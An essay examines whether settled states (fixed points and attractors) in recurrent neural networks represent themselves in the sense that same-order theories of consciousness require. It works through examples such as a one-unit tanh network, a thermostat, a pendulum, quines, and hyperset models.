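# Fixed points and attractor states in recurrent networks as candidates for self-representation

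## Attractors and self-representing states: the basic ideas

In a recurrent network, activity at one moment is part of the network's input at the next. Brains contain many such loops, and engineers build artificial ones. Given a steady input, some recurrent networks settle into a pattern of activity that the network's own rule turns back into the same pattern. Mathematicians call such a pattern a fixed point and, if nearby patterns move towards it, an attractor. Philosophers who defend same-order theories of consciousness hold that a mental state is conscious because it, or a part of it, represents that same state. Since a settled network state feeds into itself and comes out unchanged, some writers have asked whether it represents itself in the way these philosophers describe. The question is difficult largely because the two fields use the word "itself" differently.

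### States, rules and fixed points

Take a network of n units. At any moment each unit has some level of activity, so a list of n numbers describes the whole network, and one can treat the list as a point in an n-dimensional space. That point is the network's state. An update rule f carries the state at one time step to the state at the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t))

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define a dynamical system as a set of variables together with all the rules that determine how they change over time. Including all the rules is difficult for a brain circuit, because every circuit receives signals from elsewhere. They therefore treat a circuit as effectively autonomous while its inputs hold steady and do not favour one settled state over another. Changing the input effectively changes the rules, and the new rules will generally have different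 fixed points.

A fixed point is a state with x = f(x). Away from it, the residual ‖f(x) − x‖ measures how much one more update would change things. The simplest worked case comes from *Linearisation and equilibria*, a set of University of Manchester lecture notes: a single number with the rule x(t+1) = ax(t) + b. Unless a equals 1, there is exactly one fixed point, x* = b/(1 − a), and each step multiplies the distance from it by a. With a = 0.5 and b = 3 the fixed point is 6, and a start at 10 leads to 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on. Now set a = 2 and b = −6. The fixed point is still 6, but a start at 6.1 leads to 6.2, 6.4, 6.8, and the number runs away. The state 6 satisfies x = f(x) equally well under both rules, and only under the first is it an attractor. (If a = 1 and b = 0, the rule leaves everything alone and every number is a fixed point. No number then attracts any other.)

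The same test works for many units at once. Near a fixed point, a small displacement y obeys y(t+1) ≈ Ay(t), where the entries of the matrix A are slopes that give how much each unit's next activity changes for a small change in each unit's present activity. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of A, the matrix multiplies a displacement by a number, its eigenvalue λ, so after t steps the displacement is λᵗ times its original size. If every eigenvalue is below 1 in size, every small disturbance eventually dies away, and the largest eigenvalue determines how quickly. After twenty steps, about a millionth of a disturbance remains if that eigenvalue is 0.5, and about 12 per cent if it is 0.9. However, Khona and Fiete describe asymmetric networks in which a disturbance grows a good deal before it fades.

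### Basins, cycles and energy

A network can have several attractors, and its starting state determines which one it reaches. The basin of attraction of an attractor is the set of all starting states that lead to it. If a network's units take only two values, it has finitely many states (ten units give 1,024), so the states in a basin can be counted. *Basins of Attraction to Multiple Fixed Points in Discrete-time Hysteresis Neural Networks* (2026) defines an "eventually fixed point" as a state that is not itself fixed but reaches a fixed point after some number of updates, and measures a fixed point's basin by counting the eventually fixed points that lead to it.

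Unstable fixed points often lie on the boundaries between basins. One type, the saddle, attracts along some directions and repels along others. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) shows saddles lying exactly on the basin boundaries of a Hopfield network, a well-known kind of memory network. A network at a saddle would stay there, reproducing its own state, until even a tiny disturbance along a repelling direction pushed it away.

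Khona and Fiete define an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The set may be a single state, a line or ring of resting states, or a path along which the system keeps moving. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) lists the moving kinds. A limit cycle repeats its states after a finite time T. A quasi-periodic attractor oscillates but never returns exactly to an earlier state. A chaotic attractor also never repeats, and small differences in the starting state grow over time.

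Whether a state maps to itself depends on how long a step one chooses. In a limit cycle of three states, for example, no state is its own successor, but each is a fixed point of the rule "apply f three times". *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses this in a proof about recurrent policies, which are networks that control an agent in an environment. If the input repeats with period T and the update shrinks differences between states, the network's activity converges on a single cycle. The state at the start of that cycle is a fixed point of the map that advances the network by one whole period.

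Networks with symmetric weights, in which unit i influences unit j exactly as strongly as j influences i, settle into a fixed state instead of cycling. This is because each state has an energy, a number computed from the state and the connection weights, that no update can raise. Since the energy also has a lowest possible value, the network must come to rest; a cycle would have to raise the energy again to return to where it began. For the Hopfield network, Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, add the condition that units update one at a time. Large networks with strong asymmetric weights typically enter limit cycles or chaos, and Khona and Fiete point out that real brains have plenty of asymmetry simply because their excitatory and inhibitory neurons are separate.

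Real circuits are also noisy, so we shouldn't expect one to stay exactly at x = f(x). Khona and Fiete instead look for activity that stays near a small subset of the possible states, returns there after being disturbed, and persists for a long time without external input.

Attractor states drew in people who study consciousness because they have several things in common with conscious states. Both tend to be stable. Both also resolve noisy input, since a network that starts from a smudged or partial pattern settles into one of its clean ones, much as a reader sees a definite word in bad handwriting. Arguably both are also explicit, because a settled pattern commits the network to one alternative, while a passing state may leave several open. Some theorists have even identified experience with stable patterns of activity. But a state could have all of these properties and be entirely about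 the handwriting, and not about itself. The reasons to care about that difference come from philosophy.

### Higher-order and same-order theories

Drivers sometimes realize that they have driven for miles with no memory of the road. They must have been seeing it, or they would have crashed. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex, deny seeing anything in the affected part of their visual field but can still reach for objects there with about 80 per cent of normal accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* uses both cases to raise the question of what conscious perception has that unconscious perception lacks. A natural answer is what philosophers call the Transitivity Principle, which holds that a conscious mental state is one whose subject is, in some way, aware of being in it.

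If a state is conscious only when its subject is aware of it, and awareness of something involves representing it, then every conscious state requires a representation of that state. Both premises have critics; Fred Dretske, for example, denied the first.

Higher-order theorists put the representation in a separate state. In David Rosenthal's version, a perception of red becomes conscious when it causes a thought such as "I am seeing red", without the person consciously inferring it. This thought is usually unconscious itself, which stops the regress that would follow if each such thought needed another above it. But if the two states are independent, a person could have the thought without any perception of red for it to be about. Rosenthal accepts this and says that the person would still have a conscious experience, which many critics find hard to believe.

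Same-order theorists deny that our awareness of an experience is independent of the experience. In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Kriegel (2007) argues that this awareness is immediate, with no process between it and the experience, and that the easiest explanation is that the awareness is part of the experience. He works through eleven versions of this view, most of which are based on two basic ideas.

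In the bolder view, the whole state represents itself. An experience of blue represents both blue and itself, with no second state required. Kriegel's main worry is that naturalistic accounts of representation usually require the thing represented to cause the representation, and a state cannot cause itself.

In the more cautious picture, the conscious state has two parts, one of which represents the other. This leaves room for a causal link between them, but it also invites the objection that the account merely relabels a higher-order theorist's two states as one. Kriegel replies by distinguishing a sum from a complex. A heap of atoms is a sum, and it exists as long as the atoms do. A molecule is a complex, because breaking its bonds destroys it even if every atom survives. Kriegel requires the two parts of a conscious state to form a complex, bound by a real psychological process of integration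 that gives the whole causal powers the mere pair would lack. Those powers should make the difference testable. The requirement also handles the imaginary case of a blindsighted patient who prompts herself to form judgments about what she unconsciously sees. On this account, her perception remains unconscious because nothing has integrated it with her judgment.

Strictly speaking, a state in which one part represents another does not represent itself, and Kriegel counts this as an advantage of the two-part view. But he also suggests how such a state could represent itself. One part might represent the whole state by representing the other part, just as a painting can depict a cabinet by depicting its front door.

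The two pictures place different requirements on networks. The bolder one requires the whole pattern of activity to be about itself. The cautious one requires some units to represent what other units in the same pattern are doing, and something to bind them together. In an attractor, the connections between units are an obvious candidate for the binding, since cutting them destroys the attractor but leaves the units intact. Whether this coupling amounts to integration in Kriegel's sense is a separate question. I expect the hard part to be showing that some units represent what the others are doing.

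### Mapping, information and representation

Three claims about a settled state sound alike: that it maps to itself, that it carries information about itself, and that it represents itself.

Mapping to itself is a relation between a state and a rule, and a state can have it without representing itself. For example, rounding to the nearest whole number maps 4 to 4. It also maps 4.2 to 4, so 4 is an attractor with a basin, but nobody would say that the number 4 is about itself.

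Carrying information is statistical dependence: knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the standard measure. The entropy H(x) is the uncertainty about a variable x, and the mutual information between x and y is the uncertainty about x that disappears once one knows y:

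I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

If y is x itself, nothing remains uncertain about it once x is known, so H(x|x) = 0 and I(x; x) = H(x). Every variable therefore carries all the information there is about itself, whether it describes a tossed coin or a brain. This has little to do with fixed points. A network that jumps at random among a thousand patterns carries full information about its own state at each moment, though it never settles. If a network has a single attractor that captures every starting state, it always ends in the same pattern, so its settled state has zero entropy and carries no information about anything, including itself.

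A less trivial question is whether the information is in a form that anything can use. For a given rule f, the state x determines its own residual, so in principle it contains the information about whether the network has settled. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that the output of the retina similarly contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain needs a lot of further processing to make it explicit. They separate three levels at which researchers speak of representation: a state may carry information, carry useful information in a usable format, or guide what the system does next.

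The first level is too weak a standard for self-representation. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Worse, it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, so that the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. The visual system seems to have misrepresented where the object is, but the first level can't count this as an error, because the visual state still depends on the scene as reliably as before and carries as much information about it.

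A representation here is a state with content, meaning that it can be about something and can be wrong about it. One well-developed approach to explaining how information becomes content focuses on the consumer, the part of a system that uses the state to guide what it does next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes accounts on which content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. Neuroscientists who model attractors often use the word in a weaker sense. For Khona and Fiete, a representation of a set of inputs is an assignment of inputs to internal states that the network can reliably retrieve. A "representational state" in a modelling paper may therefore have no content in the philosopher's sense.

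Some ordinary sentences clearly represent themselves. "This sentence has five words" is about itself and true, while "This sentence has six words" is about itself and false. Neither is a fixed point of anything in particular. The first represents itself, rather than just happening to match the facts, because a sentence of this kind can also be wrong about itself. Two-part theories of consciousness also allow this kind of error. Vincent Picciuto has objected that nothing in Kriegel's account stops a perception of green from being integrated with the judgment "I am experiencing yellow". This is a problem for a theory of consciousness, but a similar mismatch in a network would be rather good evidence that one part represents another.

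### Whether a self-representing state is conscious

A sentence that describes its own length is not conscious, so self-representation alone is not enough for consciousness. Same-order theorists recognize this and limit their claim to mental states. Kriegel also requires the representation to be "appropriate", and he leaves open whether this involves more than the tie between a state and the awareness of it. Dretske and others explain consciousness by how a state represents the world and guides thought and action. On their view, conscious states need not represent themselves, so finding a self-representing network would not sway them.

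The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness doesn't require self-representation. According to the theory, local feedback loops in perception are enough for experience, even without any thought about the perception. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that the brain has recurrent loops everywhere, including in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness, so the theory needs to explain which loops are enough for experience.

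Ma and Kanai apply their own test to a small Hopfield network to determine whether its computational organisation belongs to the network itself or only to an observer's description. The attractors pass, since renaming all the units leaves the basins and resting patterns unchanged. The state returns after a small push but moves to a different memory if pushed across a basin boundary. A lookup table with the same inputs and outputs has no such internal structure. Ma and Kanai still do not regard the network as a plausible candidate for consciousness. Among the things they find missing is recurrent self-modelling, which is striking because every resting state of the network maps to itself.

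## Does a state that maps to itself represent itself?

The best case for answering yes starts from the simplest causal theory of content, on which a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that kind. On this theory, a thought about itself would have to cause itself, which is Kriegel's main worry about states that represent themselves. A fixed point seems to solve this problem, because a settled state causes the same state a moment later.

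### The self-causation puzzle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports a short argument by Todd Buras. Some mental states are about themselves, such as the thought "this thought is realized in brain tissue". Nothing causes itself, so some mental states are not about their causes. Gerken's *A puzzle about mental self-representation and causation* (2014) presents the difficulty as an apparent clash between three widely accepted claims: that some thoughts intrinsically represent themselves, that mental representation must meet a causal condition, and that nothing causes itself.

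The causal condition is easy to weaken in principle. Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, who developed the best-known causal theories, claimed only that the right sort of causal link is sufficient for content. Thoughts might also get content in other ways, such as from the meanings of their parts. "This thought is realized in brain tissue" could then be about itself because of what "this" and "thought" mean. This is a decent answer for thoughts with a sentence-like structure, but not for a pattern of activity in a small network, which has no part that means "this".

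Another option is to return to Kriegel's two-part account. The worry is then whether parts of a single state can cause one another. Kriegel answers with the example of a hard-boiled egg, whose hardness and boiledness both belong to the same egg even though the boiling explains the hardness.

Newman (2025), in *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation*, argues against the claim that nothing causes itself. Physicists have shown that a pool ball could, without contradiction, fall into a wormhole, travel back in time and knock itself into the pocket that led to the wormhole. Each event in such a loop helps to cause every event in it, including itself. Newman argues that the loop as a whole therefore causes itself directly. If he is right, this removes the main objection to Aristotle's and Franz Brentano's idea that a conscious state is aware of itself.

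The loop in a recurrent network is different because it is in the wiring. Signals go round it, but the events follow one another in time. The activity at step 1 causes the activity at step 2, which causes the activity at step 3, and no later step affects an earlier one. When the activity is the same at every step, one occurrence of a pattern causes another occurrence of it. This can look like self-causation because we write x for every occurrence. A candle flame at noon likewise causes the flame a second later, and we don't call that self-causation. David Lewis, whom Newman quotes, similarly said that a lasting event such as an explosion causes itself "only in a derivative sense", in that its early parts cause later ones.

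Signals take time to cross a synapse, so two neurons that keep each other firing produce a pair of interleaved chains of earlier and later events, not a loop of simultaneous causes of the kind Newman also discusses. Newman concedes that scepticism about causal loops in the brain is understandable, but he sees no reason to think them impossible.

So a fixed point meets the causal condition only for an earlier occurrence of the pattern, and the current state is at most about the state a moment ago. This doesn't satisfy a same-order theorist, who holds that a person who sees blue is aware of the present experience. A state that represents an earlier one is closer to Rosenthal's higher-order thought, although here, oddly, the two states have the same pattern.

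A defender might look at the whole process instead of momentary states. Barnden (2022), in *Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness*, identifies consciousness with a certain arrangement of "meta-causation", in which one event's causing another is itself a cause or an effect. The arrangement has an internal reflexivity that spans time. That suits a lasting pattern better, but settling into a pattern doesn't produce meta-causation. Under the rule x(t+1) = f(x(t)), the next state depends only on the present one, so the fact that one state caused another has no effect on what happens afterwards. If someone sets the network to its resting pattern by hand, it continues exactly as if it had arrived there on its own.

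### The smallest case: one unit

The argument so far has been rather abstract, and a network of one unit is enough to test it. The unit feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 2:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t))

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and +1. If the activity starts at 0.1, it goes to 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954, 0.957, and settles at about 0.9575. If it starts at 3, it goes to 1.000, 0.964, 0.959, 0.958, and approaches the same value. Negative starting values follow the same pattern with the sign reversed and settle at about −0.9575. A unit that starts at exactly 0 stays there, since tanh(0) = 0.

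At any fixed point x of this rule, the slope is 2(1 − x²). At 0 the slope is 2, so a small disturbance roughly doubles at each step, and 0 is unstable. At ±0.9575 the slope is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a small disturbance to about a sixth of its size.

From the settled value one can work out which side of zero the unit started on, and nothing more. If positive and negative starts are equally likely, this is one bit of information. If nine starts in ten are positive, it is only about 0.47 bits. The size of the start has gone. (Strictly, tanh never merges two different starts, so in exact arithmetic a trace of the size survives for ever. But the trace shrinks about sixfold per step near the fixed point, and after twenty or so steps it is too small for an ordinary computer's numbers. In a neuron, noise would bury it much sooner.)

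The unit carries only trivial information about its own present value, as every variable does. The causal argument allows it to carry information about its previous value too, but within a basin, the more strongly a state attracts, the less the present value depends on the one before. A nudge of 0.01 to the settled unit changes the next value by about 0.0017 and the one after that by about 0.0003. If small Gaussian noise disturbs the unit at every step, its present deviation from rest carries only about 0.02 bits about its previous deviation. A unit with the rule x(t+1) = x(t) would preserve its previous value perfectly, but it has no attracting points.

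The value 0.9575 is a fixed point when the unit's weight is 2, but when the weight is 3, the same value moves on to about 0.994. The value alone therefore doesn't show whether the unit has settled. That requires a further quantity, such as the residual, which some artificial networks do compute.

The unstable point at 0 also raises a difficulty. The unit is silent there and satisfies x = f(x) exactly, as does a unit that someone has switched off. If satisfying the equation were enough for self-representation, the switched-off unit would represent itself, and so would a room that a thermostat keeps at 20 degrees.

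### What the settled value would be about

Theories of content differ widely, so the equation might still be better evidence of self-representation under some than under others. Suppose the unit belongs to a simple robot. A tap on the robot's right side starts the unit at a positive value, and a tap on the left starts it at a negative one.

On a causal or informational theory, the positive state is about taps on the right, because these normally produce it. A bare correlation can't be wrong, so causal theorists allow for error by holding that only some causes determine content, such as those that operate in normal conditions. The robot's state is then wrong if a tap came from the left and noise flipped the unit afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no generally accepted way to single out these causes, but whichever way is chosen, the mistake in this example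 is about the tap.

One reply appeals to the fact that causal theories are about kinds of thing, but it faces what Fodor called the disjunction problem. In the settled unit, occurrences of +0.9575 regularly cause occurrences of +0.9575. On a causal theory, the state would therefore mean +0.9575, and it would apply to itself because the present occurrence is of that kind. But if both dogs and badly lit foxes cause a certain thought, it is unclear why the thought means "dog" rather than "dog or fox". Similarly, all the other positive values in the unit's basin also lead to +0.9575, and nothing in the dynamics favours the resting value over the others as what the state means.

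If we declare that the state means "+0.9575 is occurring", it can never be wrong, because it is true whenever the state exists. "+0.9575 occurred a moment ago" would be a slightly better candidate. In a network that reaches its resting pattern exactly, as networks of two-valued units do, this kind of content would be false at the step when the network first reaches the pattern, since a different pattern came just before. But the mistake would not affect anything in the robot.

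On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what evolution, learning or a designer selected it to do. Our robot's designer added the feedback so that the robot would remember which side the tap came from, so the state has the function of indicating that side and misrepresents when it gets the side wrong. It is much harder to see how a state could acquire the function of indicating itself. Selection requires some variants to do better than others, but every possible state correlates perfectly with itself, so no variant could do this better than another. The feedback does have the function of sustaining the state, but that doesn't make it represent the state, just as a heart's function of pumping doesn't make it represent pumping.

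These theories also make content depend on history. Williford (2018), in *Self-Representationalism, Phenomenology, and the Hard Problem*, considers an accidental atom-for-atom replica of a person. On a teleosemantic theory the replica's states might have no content, which Williford counts against using such theories to explain consciousness. Similarly, an accidental copy of the robot's unit would have the same rule and fixed points as the original but would represent nothing on this theory, so x = f(x) can't be what gives the original its content.

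If resemblance were enough for representation, a state that maps to itself would represent itself, but so would every other object, since everything resembles itself perfectly. Stampe illustrates a related problem with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The picture looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because of her part in producing it. Successive occurrences of a settled state are also alike, so resemblance alone can't determine whether the state at noon represents itself, the state just before or the state just after. More careful theories compare the relations among several states with the relations among several things, as one might compare a map with a town. The robot's two resting values are related to each other somewhat as right is to left. Comparing a state with itself, however, can't reveal any mismatch, so it leaves no room for the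 kind of error a map can contain.

Finally, content may depend on how a consumer uses the state. The robot's motor uses the unit's value as a guide to the tap if it turns the robot towards the tap's side. A defender of self-representation can say that the unit is also a consumer of its own state, because its next value depends on its present one. But a use bears on content only if its success depends on whether the state is right. If someone pushes the unit from 0.9575 down to 0.90, its next value is 0.947, and it soon comes back to rest. This looks like error correction, but a marble pushed away from the bottom of a bowl also comes back to rest, so the return alone doesn't show that the unit is correcting an error.

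Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, base a definition of self-representation on the motivational properties that self-representing mental tokens must have. The unit's value affects only its next value and the motor, and the motor responds to it as a sign of the tap. Self-representation would require some part of the robot to use the value as information about the unit. For example, a monitor might slow the robot down until the unit had settled. The monitor could be wrong, for instance if its connection to the unit broke. But it would have to track the residual, and x = f(x) can hold without anything tracking it.

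### Eigenforms

Some writers see self-reference in the mathematics of fixed points itself. Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of second-order cybernetics (which treats the observer as part of the system under study), suggested that the familiar objects of experience are fixed points of the operations of perception. Kauffman (2011), in *Eigenforms and Quantum Physics*, writes this as O(A) = A, where O is the observer and A is the object, and calls the fixed point an eigenform. A chair would be an eigenform if we kept perceiving the same chair when we looked again or walked round it.

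Perception may well have this kind of stability. But A in the equation is the chair, and a chair that looks the same twice is not about itself. Kauffman (2015), in *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction*, discusses a more promising example, von Foerster's sentence "I am the observed relation between myself and observing myself." This makes "I" a fixed point of the transformation

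T(x) = "the observed relation between x and observing x"

and it does sound like a description of a self. However, the self-observation comes from the word "observing", which von Foerster put into T. If T(x) is "the average of x and x" instead, then every number is a fixed point and no observing goes on anywhere.

Kauffman also gives a recipe that shows how easy it can be to construct fixed points. It uses a domain in which every element also acts as a function on the elements. For any element a, define G by Gx = a(xx). Applying G to itself gives GG = a(GG), so GG is a fixed point of a. If a is negation, GG is a statement equivalent to its own denial, which is Russell's paradox in another form.

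Some eigenforms also lie outside the process that should generate them. Applied repeatedly to +1, the rule R(x) = −1/x alternates between −1 and +1. A fixed point would need x² = −1, which no real number satisfies, so Kauffman uses the complex number i. He also treats an infinite nest of boxes as a fixed point, because drawing one more box around it changes nothing, and remarks, "We do not make it. We imagine it." This works in mathematics, but a physical network can settle only into a state it can occupy.

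### Sets that contain themselves

Ordinary set theory doesn't allow a set to be a member of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) describes an alternative that does. The simplest set this alternative adds is Ω = {Ω}, whose only member is itself. Ω is a fixed point of the operation that turns x into {x}.

Miranker and Zuckerman (2008), in *Mathematical Foundations of Consciousness*, build a theory of consciousness from such sets. They turn a neural network into a graph, with a node for each neuron and an arrow for each synapse. They then assign each node a set whose members are the sets assigned to the nodes it points to, and an axiom guarantees that there is exactly one such assignment. A single node with an arrow to itself gets Ω. They also add to each node's set a label that records the strengths of its active inputs, and propose that the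 result encodes a "preconscious experience" associated with that neuron. To model awareness, they use a "consciousness operator" that selects some members of a set.

The graph depends on the wiring, so a network with loops gets these sets whether its activity settles, cycles or wanders. Without the labels, the sets barely distinguish one network from another, because every node gets Ω if every neuron connects to at least one neuron. The labels are empty when no neuron is active, so a silent network with this wiring would also have Ω at every node, even with the labels.

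Miranker and Zuckerman's axioms for consciousness operators require the awareness that an operator selects from a set to be a subset of that set, and not to have the original set as a member. Ω, whose only member is itself, has only two subsets, Ω and the empty set. The axioms rule out Ω because it has Ω as a member, so the awareness selected from Ω is empty, which is an odd result for the purest case of self-containment. Membership is also the wrong relation for representation, since the set {Paris} contains Paris without being about it.

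Goertzel (2011), in *Hyperset Models of Self, Will and Reflective Consciousness*, uses the same mathematics more cautiously. He notes that one can consistently write f = f(f), but concedes that "this simple equation itself does not tell you much about consciousness". His definition adds declarative content. Someone is reflectively conscious of a tree when they have in mind that their reflective consciousness of the tree correlates with the tree being a pattern in their mind. A finite brain would hold only the first few layers of this self-referring definition, and an observer could use the infinite set to describe them compactly. On this model, each layer already has content about the layer below, so the fixed point summarizes self-representation that something else has to supply. Goertzel presents this as a hypothesis that researchers might one day test with neuroimaging or records of AI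 systems at work.

### Consciousness as convergence

Two proposals from 2025 apply fixed points directly to consciousness. Kim (2025), in *A Recursive Stability Model of Qualia*, models qualia (the felt qualities of experience) as fixed-point states of neural circuits that recursively reference their own outputs. The idea has some appeal because a pain seems to exist only insofar as someone is aware of it. Kim says the mathematics captures a "necessary equivalence between existence and self-awareness". Kim's candidates include attractor networks in hippocampal area CA3, prefrontal circuits with sustained activity, and Hopfield-like structures in the attention mechanisms of language models. Kim also cites basic feedback loops in cells as foundational examples of recursion.

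A circuit that takes its own output as input, as our one unit does, uses that output, but using something is not enough to refer to it. If we counted feedback as self-awareness, the equivalence between settled states and self-awareness would be true by definition, because a settled state lasts only as long as it keeps reproducing itself. But the same would be true of the feedback loops in a single cell, and Kim's conference abstract gives no criterion that would exclude them.

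Camlin (2025), in *Consciousness in AI*, offers a proof that language models can have "functional consciousness". In Camlin's notation, the model's internal state follows

A(n+1) = f(A(n), s(n)) + ε(n)

where s(n) is the text that the model receives and ε(n) is noise. Camlin calls the distance between successive states "epistemic tension" and defines consciousness as the stabilization of the internal state under this tension, explicitly "not as subjective awareness". The proof assumes that after some number of steps f always brings two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Convergence is then more or less built in, and consciousness follows from convergence by definition. Our one unit meets the same dynamical condition if it starts above zero and the noise is small.

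Camlin's evidence comes from TinyLLaMA, a small language model. In a two-dimensional plot, the model's internal states contract into what Camlin identifies as a doughnut-shaped attractor. The tension stays within bounds but doesn't decay, and Camlin reads this as confirmation that the state has stabilized. As a network approaches a fixed point, however, its steps get smaller, as the unit's did on the way to 0.9575. One would expect steps that don't shrink from a cycle, or from a state that new text and noise keep changing.

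### Programs that contain their own description

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish self-reference from merely iterating x(t+1) = f(x(t)). They define a self-referential entity as one that contains a description or representation of its own structure, state or rules. Their mathematical test for this is poor, because a system can pass it without containing any such description. The test requires f to pair states one to one and to preserve the relations between neighbouring states. A turning wheel meets both requirements, and the function tanh(2x) very nearly does, since it never gives two inputs the same output and always preserves their order.

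Their examples are more convincing. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. Here is a short one in Python:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text between the quotation marks is a template for the whole program. The command at the end inserts a copy of the template into the template and prints the result. John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has two similar parts, a tape that describes the machine and a mechanism that builds whatever the tape describes.

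In a quine, we can identify the description, what it describes, and the part that uses it. The description can also be wrong. If someone misspells "print" inside the quotation marks, the program still runs, but its output no longer matches its source code. The one-unit network has no corresponding parts and no corresponding kind of error.

Quines are also fixed points, which may be why people confuse the two ideas. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable transformation f of programs, some program e does exactly what f(e) does. If f turns each program x into the program "print x", then e prints its own source code. But if f leaves every program unchanged, then every program is a fixed point, including those that contain no description of themselves. A quine refers to itself because its transformation treats the input as text to reproduce, whereas tanh(2x) only doubles a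 number and compresses the result to between −1 and 1.

### Whether self-representation would explain consciousness

Would a recurrent network be conscious if it had a description of itself, a part that read the description, and some chance of error? Kenneth Williford, who prefers same-order theories to their representational rivals, holds in *Representationalisms, Subjective Character, and Self-Acquaintance* that an experience always appears to someone because each episode of consciousness is aware of itself. But he describes this awareness as acquaintance rather than representation. Acquaintance, unlike representation, requires its object to exist.

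Acquaintance fits fixed points better than representation does in one respect, since it doesn't require the possibility of error. But Williford thinks that conscious episodes are acquainted with themselves because of some intrinsic property. Being a fixed point isn't an intrinsic property of the value 0.9575, because it is a fixed point only in relation to a rule.

Williford uses the example of a beaver's tail splash in one argument against relying on representation. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn each other of danger, and the philosopher Ruth Millikan points out that the splash represents, among other things, the time at which it occurs. The splash is therefore partly about itself, and it has a consumer, since other beavers act on it. Nobody thinks the splash is conscious, and it wouldn't become conscious if it represented an earlier splash or the splash of a front paw at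 the same moment.

Williford concludes that what a state represents, even if it represents itself, isn't enough to explain why the state is conscious. Thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, so it is unclear why a state should become conscious by representing itself. A same-order theorist can add that the state must also play the right role in the rest of the mind. Williford allows that this might help, but he thinks the role would help just as much if the state represented only tables and chairs.

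## Thermostats, pendulums and two-neuron loops

Almost anything that comes to rest satisfies x = f(x), including a marble in a bowl and a cup of tea that has gone cold. As a criterion for self-representation, the equation therefore faces a liberality objection, because systems that plainly don't represent themselves also satisfy it. A pendulum, a thermostat and a pair of neurons all settle, but they don't all fail to represent themselves for the same reason.

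### Three systems that settle

A weight on a string is released 10 degrees to one side. If friction leaves each swing four fifths as wide as the last, the weight comes back to 8 degrees, then 6.4, then about 5.1, and eventually hangs still. Its state consists of an angle and a speed. Both are now zero and will still be zero a second later, so x = f(x), and the weight returns to this state after a small push. The pendulum even contains a feedback loop of a sort, since its angle and speed each determine how the other changes.

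The resting pendulum represents nothing. It settles in the same place whichever way it was pushed, so it doesn't even keep a record of the push. But a builder can use the same weight and string as a plumb line, and then the direction of the string represents the vertical. It can also misrepresent the vertical, as when a steady wind blows the string to one side. The builder's use gives the string content without changing how it settles, and that content is about the vertical, not the string.

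A thermostat has a better claim to content, because something inside the system uses the sensor. Many household thermostats only switch the heater on and off, so the room's temperature goes up and down in a cycle and never reaches a fixed point. Others adjust the heat smoothly. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and the dial is at 20. In each ten-minute step, the room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor temperature T and the outdoor temperature, and gains 0.4 degrees for every degree by which the sensor's reading S falls short of 20:

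T(t+1) = T(t) + 0.1(5 − T(t)) + 0.4(20 − S(t))

If the sensor is accurate, a room that starts at 10 degrees goes to 13.5, 15.25 and 16.1, and settles at 17. It stays below 20 because the heater runs only while there is a shortfall. If a lamp beside the sensor makes it read 2 degrees too high, the room settles at 15.4 degrees while the sensor reads 17.4. The system still satisfies x = f(x) exactly, so whether a state maps to itself doesn't depend on whether its content is accurate.

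The sensor in older thermostats is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. People install a thermostat to heat a room, so it does its job only if the bend is a good guide to the room's temperature. The bend depends most directly on the strip's own temperature, so one could argue that the strip represents its own temperature. But when a nearby lamp warms the strip, the bend matches the strip's temperature perfectly and the people in the room are still cold. Even if the bend did represent the strip's temperature, it would not represent itself, because the bend and the temperature are different properties of the strip.

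Philosophers have long argued about whether a thermostat has beliefs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought it useful to credit one with beliefs such as "the room is too cold". John Searle replied that a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats can't explain the difference between things with minds and things without them. Daniel Dennett pointed out that the same simple device could control a bath or an oven, so little ties its states to rooms in particular. Richer connections to a room, he argued, would make the content more definite. They disagreed about how much content a thermostat's states have, but they only considered content about the room.

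The third system is a pair of neurons that excite each other. Let each neuron's next activity depend on the other's present activity r through the function

g(r) = r²/(r² + 0.16)

This stays near zero for weak input and approaches 1 for strong input. The pair can rest with both neurons silent or with both at 0.8, since 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8. If a brief pulse raises both to 0.1, their activity fades to 0.06, 0.02 and 0.003. If it raises both to 0.3, their activity climbs to 0.36, 0.45, 0.56, 0.66 and so on up to 0.8, and stays there with no further input. The dividing line is an unstable resting point at 0.2. When both neurons start below it, their activity fades, and when both start above it, their activity settles at 0.8. The active state therefore carries the information that a strong enough pulse arrived earlier.

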